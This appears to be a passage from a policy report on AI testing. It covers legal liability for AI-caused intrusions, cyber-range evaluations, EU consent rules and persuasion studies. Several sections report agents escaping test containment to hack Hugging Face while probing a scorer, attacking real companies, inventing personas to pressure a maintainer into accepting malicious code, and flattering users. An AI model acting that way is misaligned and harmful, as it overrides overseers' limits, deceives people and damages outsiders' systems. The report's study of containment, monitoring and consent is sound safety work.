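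A California law in force since January 1 prevents a developer or user of AI from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This should help plaintiffs most in negligence cases, where a company might otherwise blame its model. Under California's anti-hacking law, a plaintiff must still prove that the company acted knowingly.

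When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion, and none appears to have done so by early December. Courts also have not settled whether removing safeguards for a test is reckless, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and a contractor who misunderstood each other. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. On the facts known so far, a criminal conviction seems unlikely and a negligence claim much more promising. The next company to have such an accident will be in a weaker position, because it will have difficulty arguing that the danger was unforeseeable.

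### The closed range

The lawful alternative is a cyber range, where the tester owns every computer, so no outsider needs to consent. The UK AI Security Institute has built one that simulates a company network. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

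With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes almost one time in five. The results are better evidence that the models can complete the attack. Even one success means a model carried out the whole sequence without human help, and an attacker could keep trying.

A defended company would be harder to attack than the institute's range, which has no security staff looking for intruders and no software that reacts to them. The range also doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms, while in a real company one such action could end the attack.

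Defenders could greatly reduce a model's success rate because the attack has 32 steps. Suppose they had a 5% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. The chance of passing every step unnoticed would be 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that finished the undefended range in 60% of attempts would then succeed in only about 12%. If the chance of detection were 2% per step, it would succeed in about 31%. Testers cannot learn from the range which figure is closer for a particular company. They could add defenders to it, but they would have to guess how alert to make them.

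### The tests that reached other people's computers

OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that the company had meant to isolate from the internet. The July 2026 test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model drove most of the activity. The agents could install software through an internal service that had a limited connection to the internet, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get out.

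Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI-safety organizations, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers.

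The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read material that outsiders would not normally see, but they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that, except where they marked otherwise, the redactions did not affect anything important to their conclusions.

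The agents gained control of dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and passwords. According to Schneier's post, the customer content they reached consisted of five datasets, apparently connected with the benchmark. The agents also entered a customer's application on another cloud service and took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to the agents on July 20 and notified Hugging Face.

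Better containment alone might not have been enough, because the test also encouraged the agents to look for a way around it. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know what this meant.

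OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations, beginning in April. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises run with a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

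The models could reach the live internet without breaking out of a test environment. When one could not find its fictional target, it broke into a real company with the same name and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published harmful software on a public site. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and it then took that company's passwords. The third tried about 9,000 targets before it got into one company's application. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

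These six runs were about one in every 23,500. Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of them, so spot checks are a poor safeguard against rare failures.

The models also reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but warned that three incidents are not an experiment. The exercises and the evidence available to each model were different, so the apparent improvement in newer models could easily be a coincidence.

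The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, while it compared two cyber ranges using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The Mythos 5 figure probably overstates how often the model would do this independently, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

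In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure a project volunteer to approve the change, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier. Some agents had wrongly inferred from faulty instructions that they could not solve the task as intended, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. The institute's monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

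Meta and Google also reported cases connected with Irregular. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says Meta found that its systems had hacked into places they should not have. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* mentions unauthorized access during a cybersecurity evaluation at Google. When several developers use the same contractor, one weakness in its procedures can affect all of them, so each developer needs to do its own check of the contractor's network.

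### How testing has changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 and kept the ones run with outside partners suspended for several weeks. It said testers should check every route to the internet before an evaluation begins and watch the records as it runs. It also said it would examine its contractors' security more closely. It thought the models might have stayed offline if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were off limits.

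OpenAI paused part of its training and delayed its largest planned run. It is moving risky tests to machines that are more isolated, with more barriers between them and the internet, so that breaking into one service should no longer be enough to reach it. OpenAI also requires software to check the written reasoning of any model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. The company calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after seeing what the agents had done.

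When the monitoring produces one of its most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In July, the agents took about 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in less than two days, an average of at least 175 every half hour. OpenAI plans to have the most serious alerts shut down a test automatically, which would remove most of this delay.

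The AI Security Institute now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access. It is adding finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

Testers could also reduce the danger by leaving more of a model's ordinary safeguards on. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. But the safeguards might also hide the ability the tester wanted to measure.

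### The official inquiries

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. No prosecutor appears to have brought criminal charges by early December, although an executive order of June 2 directed the US Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases involving AI. In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (PYMNTS, *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*), asking for documents about the incidents and about the companies' marketing and privacy policies.

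Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI on September 29, under California law. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's systems from entering other people's computers without authorization. The group argues that it can sue because it spent staff time and money responding to the incident, though it does not claim that the agents hacked it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If a judge decides that the group suffered no injury that entitles it to sue, the case could end without a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the anti-hacking law.

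Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the state wants to bar the company from developing new models unless a third party has approved their safeguards, a restriction that would affect far more than hacking tests.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to KPBS, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) quotes the complaint as calling the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". California also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI replied that it had cooperated with the state and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found.

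California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants damages and an order to stop the conduct. These claims may not require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended an intrusion, so a court could rule on how carefully companies must run such tests without deciding what intent means under the CFAA. None of the three lawsuits appears to have reached a judgment by early December.

### Is live access worth the risk?

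Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. A model might need to download a tool or read about a newly discovered flaw. Live access can also reveal behavior that nobody thought to look for. For example, the AI Security Institute had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people before this case. A closed range could have imitated the software site, with actors playing the volunteers, but only if the designers had suspected that the model might try to deceive people.

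Much of this does not require an open connection. Testers can copy software and reference material into the range beforehand and update them between runs. This is slower, and the model might need something that nobody copied. But it is safer than a limited live link like the one in OpenAI's test, which the agents used to get out.

A range that imitates real companies more closely may also add risk, because a model that gets out by accident has fewer clues that it has left, as happened in Anthropic's tests. Testers can reduce this risk by telling the model exactly which systems it may attack. But Opus 4.7 kept going after it recognized that its target was real, so instructions cannot replace a network that has no route to anyone else's systems.

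A company can volunteer its own network for tests against real defenders. The electricity company could let a model attack an isolated part of its system while its security staff looked for the intruder and someone stood ready to disconnect the model immediately. The test would include the defenders that the 32-step range lacks, and it would be lawful as long as the model stayed on the company's machines. The company would probably not allow an attack on equipment needed to keep the power on, so the test would still provide little evidence about whether a model could cause a blackout.

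Open access to the rest of the internet is much harder to justify. It gave the AI Security Institute valuable evidence, but it put strangers at risk without their consent, and one of them had to recognize an attack he had not been warned about. Until testers can reliably stop a model before it affects outsiders, the better rule is to keep hacking tests on closed networks and allow live targets only where the owner has agreed. Testers would then learn less about how a model treats people who do not know they are part of a test.

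## When must customers or the public consent to being part of a test?

A company in the United States can usually test a new version of its chatbot on its customers without asking them. The main federal rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, cover studies that a federal agency conducts or pays for. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must approve most of these studies in advance, and researchers normally need each participant's informed consent. A company that funds its own experiment on its customers has neither obligation.

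The Common Rule would not cover every product test, even if the test were federally funded, because it defines research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two versions of an assistant to decide which to sell can argue that it only wants to learn about its own product.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds, without their knowledge, to test whether seeing fewer cheerful or gloomy posts affected the mood of their own posts. The effect was tiny, but many people were outraged when a scientific journal published the results in 2014. The journal's editors published a note of concern about the lack of consent, though they accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

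Some companies have to follow the federal standards for research on people. Maryland applies them to all such research in the state, whoever funds it. Many universities review all their researchers' studies, and scientific journals usually ask for evidence of ethical approval. A company can avoid these last two requirements if it doesn't work with university researchers or publish its results.

### Other laws that protect customers

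The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. The hypothetical experiment in which a chat company turns off gambling warnings for half its customers could well meet this test. Bankruptcy is a substantial injury, and customers can hardly guard against the loss of a warning if they don't know it is gone. If the company had advertised the warnings, the experiment could also be deceptive.

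A narrower California law, in effect since 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company that wanted to compare AI and human salespeople without telling customers which they were talking to would need to consider whether the test would break this law.

Medical products have the strictest rules. The Food and Drug Administration requires ethics review and, in most cases, informed consent for trials of medical devices, even those without federal funding. If a device poses a significant risk, the agency must also approve the trial. Since January 2024, ethics boards can waive consent for some minimal-risk trials. Whether a health chatbot counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, so a program meant to diagnose heart disease is much more likely to count than one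 meant to suggest exercises.

A company is also responsible for what an experimental chatbot tells people. In the best-known case, from Canada, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

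In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision's reasoning applies easily to experiments, although the case did not involve one and the decision does not bind American courts, or even other Canadian ones. A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's wrong answer has the same complaint whether or not the company was comparing two versions of the chatbot. Such liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it only compensates people afterwards and does not give them a chance to refuse to be part of a test.

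British law is broadly similar. Medical trials need ethical review, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies for unfair commercial practices, but no general statute requires a company to get consent before it experiments with an ordinary product. In all these places, privacy law separately limits what a company may do with the conversations it stores.

### The EU's rules for tests on real people

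The European Union's AI Act requires consent in advance for tests of some systems. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on sale or into use, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer can therefore test a system on invented data without following the Act, but must follow it when testing on members of the public. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

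Real-world testing has a specific meaning in the Act. It is a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 60 sets the conditions for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The main conditions are these:

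- The developer must submit a testing plan to the national authority that supervises AI products and obtain its approval. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, thirty days of silence counts as approval unless national law requires an express decision.
- It must register the test in an EU database.
- It may run the test for no longer than necessary and for six months at most, with one possible extension of up to six months.
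- It must give appropriate protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability.
- It must have qualified people overseeing the test.
- It must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Under *Article 60*, participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their personal data. The developer must report serious incidents to the authority and either fix the problem at once or suspend the test. The developer remains liable under ordinary European and national law for any damage the test causes, so a signed consent form does not transfer the risk to the participant.

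To obtain consent under *Article 61*, the developer must explain the test's purpose, conditions, expected length and possible inconvenience in clear language before it begins. The developer must also tell people that they can refuse or leave without being disadvantaged, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed. The consent must be dated and documented, and each person must receive a copy. Agreeing to long terms while opening an account would not satisfy these rules. Consent to the test is separate from consent under data-protection law, as Springlex's *Article 61* notes, so a developer may need both.

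Police forces can run a law-enforcement test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must not harm the people involved and the tester must delete their data afterwards. The Act has no equivalent exception for companies or universities that think consent would distort their results.

Article 60 applies only to tests done before a system goes on the market or into service. A company that experiments with a high-risk system it already sells would have other duties under the Act, but not this duty to get each person's consent first.

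### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to make more systems eligible for real-world testing. Article 60 of the Act originally covered only the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring. It now also covers AI in several kinds of regulated products, including medical devices, lifts and toys, though any existing rules on testing those products still apply.

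A new Article 60a covers another group of products, including cars, aircraft, trains and industrial machinery. Each EU country may decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products. A country that wants to allow them must first adopt rules for the tests and notify the European Commission. Every developer must also agree a testing plan with the authorities.

Article 60a repeats most of Article 60's conditions, including informed consent, but leaves out the requirement that the system's decisions be reversible, probably because nobody can reverse a car's braking decision after a collision. The consent requirement is also harder to apply on a road. The Act defines a subject of testing as someone who participates in the test. A passenger clearly participates, but it is much less clear whether a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car does, and the developer could not get consent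 from everyone on the street.

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, but its provisions apply at different times. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives August 2 as the date for the expanded testing rules.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulating people into significantly harmful decisions | February 2, 2025 |
| Real-world testing and consent (Articles 60, 60a and 61) | August 2, 2026 |
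| Main duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring tool in the EU without meeting the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, but the Act's rules on testing the tool before sale already apply. A company that wants to avoid asking for consent may therefore find it easier to skip the test and start selling. It could also argue that the testing rules do not bind it yet, because the article that defines "high-risk" has been postponed. The better reading seems to be that they do, since Article 60 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses, but no court appears to have considered the question.

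### Trying a hiring tool on real applicants

Suppose a software company has built a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain in an EU country agrees to try it. Employment is one of the listed high-risk areas (WilmerHale, *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act*, 2024), so Article 60 applies. The software company submits a plan and waits for approval. It also signs an agreement with the supermarket that sets out who is responsible for what.

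The application form then has to explain the test and ask each applicant to take part. Applicants may suspect that refusing will count against them, and if they do, their consent is not freely given. The supermarket can reduce this problem by not telling recruiters who refused and by assessing those applicants in the usual way. If a 17-year-old or someone with a disability applies, the supermarket needs suitable protections, such as checking that the tool does not penalize a gap in employment caused by illness.

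A rejection is hard to reverse once someone else has the job, so the safest arrangement would be for a recruiter to review every application the tool ranks low before the supermarket rejects anyone. But if recruiters correct all the tool's mistakes, the company will not learn what happens when a busy supermarket relies on it.

Requiring consent can also make discrimination harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 200 are over 50, and the tool would shortlist 20% of the older applicants and 30% of the younger ones. If everyone took part, the company would have about an 87% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 40% of the older applicants and 70% of the younger ones agreed, the test would include 80 older and 560 younger people, and the chance would fall to about 54%. The result could also be misleading if the older people who refused were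 the ones the tool was least likely to shortlist.

Even if everyone took part, the test might end too soon to show whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good employees, which the supermarket presumably wants to know. Learning that could take more than a year, and the test can last 12 months at most.

The company could instead apply to join a regulatory sandbox, a program in which developers test systems under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus gives each EU country until August 2, 2027, to have one running. But according to WilmerHale, processing personal data in the sandbox must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. The tool could therefore rank applicants as a test but could not help decide whom to hire.

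### Why most AI safety tests fall outside these rules

Articles 60 and 61 would not apply to most of the tests in the earlier sections. They cover high-risk systems that a developer is testing for their intended purpose, and helping someone make a virus is not a chatbot's intended purpose. A dangerous capability also doesn't by itself put a general-purpose model on the high-risk list. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. The consent requirement in uplift trials, such as Active Site's, comes from ordinary research ethics.

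Tests of AI persuasion fall close to the boundary of the consent requirement. The high-risk list includes AI intended to influence an election or how people vote, so a political consultancy would need consent to test a campaign chatbot on European voters. A university measuring how persuasive a general model is might be able to rely on the research exemption. Since August 2026, the Act has also required developers to design conversational systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This makes a secret test of a commercial chatbot in the EU hard to defend, even when the chatbot is not high-risk.

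Two persuasion studies show how much it matters whether researchers ask people first. In one, researchers experimented on members of an online forum without telling them, while the other study used paid volunteers.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds in ordinary online discussions. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds, so deltas are a convenient measure of persuasion.

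For about four months from November 2024, the researchers used several accounts to post replies without disclosing that AI had written them. They compared three approaches. In the first, they gave the model only the original post. In the second, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. The third used a model trained on replies that had won deltas. The researchers said they had checked every reply for harmful content before posting it.

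In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI replies changed people's minds three to six times as often as human replies did. The comparison is weak because human members chose which posts to answer, while the researchers chose the posts for the AI, so the two groups of replies were not answering the same people under the same conditions. Some of the replies counted as human may also have come from other people's bots.

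The AI also invented personal histories, posing in different replies as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A reader persuaded by a supposed victim may have been responding to the false identity more than to the argument. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of the AI's arguments from the effect of its false identities.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and told members in April. They objected that the researchers had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, had profiled people without permission and had used members as unwilling subjects. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using old posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members.

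The university's ethics commission had advised the researchers in advance to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to stop publication, arguing that the findings were valuable and the risks small. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the experiment, which was run on forum members without their consent, produced no peer-reviewed result. The university promised stricter reviews.

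### The experiment on paid volunteers

For *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question with 6,923 adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Participants earned about £12 an hour. A University of Oxford ethics committee and a review board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the work. All participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether they would be talking to a person or an AI.

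In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. A computer chose the partner at random. Some participants instead chatted about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured every effect against that group. AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average.

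| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practicing against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when it had to keep its messages as short as theirs and write them at the same speed.

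Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behavior. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Of the people in the opinion experiments, 2,782 responded, most about ten months after their conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation with a persuasive AI therefore seems to change most people's views only slightly in the long run, though repeated conversations might do more.

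### Does consent spoil the measurement?

The Zurich researchers argued that they had to keep people unaware to test persuasion realistically. People who know they are facing an AI may be more suspicious of it, or may argue harder to prove that a machine can't influence them. People who know they are in a study may pay more attention than usual, or say what they think the researchers want to hear. People who agree to take part may be unusually open to persuasion.

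The first worry is the easiest to answer, because people can consent to a study without being told which partner they have. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld that information and still obtained consent. Participants may often have guessed when their partner was an AI, since the unrestricted AI replied almost instantly with messages of nearly 300 words. But suspicion does not seem to have made them harder to persuade. When the AI had to write more slowly and briefly, participants found it more human but less persuasive. The researchers also note that labeling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

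The follow-up survey partly eases the concern that people were trying to please the researchers, because they would have had little reason to do so ten months later. But it cannot show how much of the lost effect was real persuasion that wore off and how much was politeness from the start.

Selection is a harder problem, because volunteers may respond differently from everyone else. Suppose 20% of the public would join such a study and AI moves their opinions by 12.9 points. If it would have no effect on everyone else, the average for the whole public would be only 2.6 points. If others would respond in the same way, the average would be 12.9. A study of volunteers cannot show where the true average lies between these figures. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, which makes a very large difference between volunteers and others less likely, but everyone in those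 subgroups had volunteered.

Studying people in secret does not necessarily produce a representative sample. The people the Zurich researchers studied had gone to a forum and asked strangers to change their minds, so they were not very typical of the public. Secrecy gave the researchers a natural setting, but they gave up randomly assigning people to human or AI partners. Random assignment was more important than a natural setting for their claim that AI was better at changing minds.

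One proposed compromise is delayed disclosure, in which researchers conceal part of a study and explain it afterwards. Psychologists have long done this, and it works well when people have agreed to take part and the concealed detail is harmless. But it is a poor replacement for consent. By the time the Reddit users found out, they could no longer refuse, and some had already described painful experiences to a machine posing as a fellow victim. After a persuasion study, researchers should also correct any false claims the AI made. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants mostly could not tell them apart.

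Under the Common Rule, an ethics board can also waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, the waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare, and the researchers could not practicably do the work otherwise. The researchers should also inform people afterwards where appropriate. The Reddit experiment would have had difficulty meeting these conditions because it profiled people and used invented stories of trauma. The later study also shows that researchers could practicably measure AI's persuasiveness with consent. A waiver would be easier to justify for a question that a study of consenting volunteers cannot answer, such as whether people in a public forum notice undisclosed AI.

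It is usually best to ask people to agree to a range of possible conditions. The consent form could tell them that their conversation partner may be a person or an AI, that the partner may try to change their opinion, and that they will learn the details afterwards. Everyone then has the same reason to be suspicious, so the comparison between human and AI partners remains fair, even if both are somewhat less persuasive than they would be elsewhere. The Common Rule exempts some harmless behavioral studies of adults from full review when participants agree in advance that researchers may mislead them about the purpose.

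A forum's moderators could announce that some replies over the next three months may come from AI, and let members exclude their own posts. This would not be individual consent, and people who missed the announcement could still be upset, but members would have some choice. Many would probably stop thinking about the test during the three months, and their behavior would then be closer to normal.

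Whether a company needs its customers' consent should depend on what the test could do to them. Asking millions of people to approve a slightly different greeting would be pointless, and most would ignore the request. Consent matters more when a test takes away a protection. The chat company could learn much of what it wants to know without removing its existing gambling warnings, by giving a randomly chosen half of its customers a stronger version. It would find out whether stronger warnings help, but not how much the current ones do, and no customer would be worse off than before the test.

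## What can a company learn from the live use of its model?

Once a model is on sale, its developer can see what it does in millions of real conversations. These records are good evidence of how the model usually behaves with customers, but poor evidence of whether it could help someone make a virus or black out a city.

The version that customers use refuses dangerous requests, so if it never gives a dangerous answer, the model may be unable to give one or its safeguards may have worked. Few customers attempt serious harm, which leaves few cases to learn from. If ten customers tried to make a pathogen with the model's help and all ten failed, the true success rate for such people could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In practice the company would not know whether they had failed, because the laboratory work happens out of its sight and anyone who succeeded would be unlikely to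 report it. The company would probably learn of a success only after someone had been hurt.

Companies use live traffic mainly to study how often a new version of a model misbehaves in ordinary ways, such as by flattering people, lying about its work or exceeding its instructions.

### Letting some customers try it first

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to its staff or a small share of its customers, then to larger groups, and stops if something goes wrong. OpenAI restricted Astra's first use as a coding agent even among its own employees, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

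In a staged release, the earliest users bear the risk. If 10,000 people get the model first and it seriously misleads one user in 1,000, it will mislead about ten of them, and the company may well hear about it. If it misleads one in 100,000, there is only about a 10% chance that it misleads anyone in the first group. Each stage must also last long enough for harm to appear, which could take months for a growing dependence on the chatbot.

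An A/B test assigns customers at random to the old or the new version and compares the two groups. Random assignment makes it unlikely that anything other than the model caused a large difference. The people who get the new version bear the risk, usually without knowing it, since American companies rarely need consent for such a test. The method works well for common effects on things the company already records, such as customers' ratings. Detecting rare effects requires very large groups. By the formula used earlier for the laboratory trial, a company would need about 235,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some failure from 10 to 20 per 100,000.

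### The flattering update of April 2025

Even a large A/B test can mislead a company that measures the wrong thing. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the company's model more flattering. Automatic evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process and launched the update anyway. By Sunday, April 27, it could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on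 Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thought several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, so this signal could reward flattery. The A/B test had the same weakness because it also relied partly on what users liked, and testing more people would only have measured their approval more precisely. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

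The company promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about the model's behavior block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to run an occasional "alpha" stage with volunteers. They would know they were trying something unfinished, but people who enjoy trying new software may be less vulnerable to a flattering chatbot than other customers.

### Testing without showing customers the answers

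In shadow mode, a company sends each customer's message to both its old model and a new one but shows the customer only the old model's answer. Customers can't act on bad advice from the new model, so the remaining risk to them is mostly to their privacy. The company can detect bad answers to current questions, including questions about that morning's news, but it can't learn how customers would respond to the new model, because their next message is a reply to the old one. If the new model can take actions, such as buying a plane ticket, the company must also disconnect it from the real services so that the two models don't both take the same action.

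Replay is similar but uses stored conversations. The company cuts a conversation off after one of the customer's messages and has the new model write the next answer. It can do this before any customer has used the model, and repeat it for every version it considers releasing. The main risk to customers is again to their privacy.

OpenAI has used stored conversations in two ways. By late 2025, it was reporting results on "Production Benchmarks", which it built from especially difficult real conversations, in documents such as the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but their error rates do not apply to ordinary use because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers also published early work on replay, which uses a random sample of conversations, so the company can treat the failure rate as a forecast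 for the new model.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is the full study of this method. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Another model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after release.

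Among failures that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of failure that OpenAI's difficult prompts also covered, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off:

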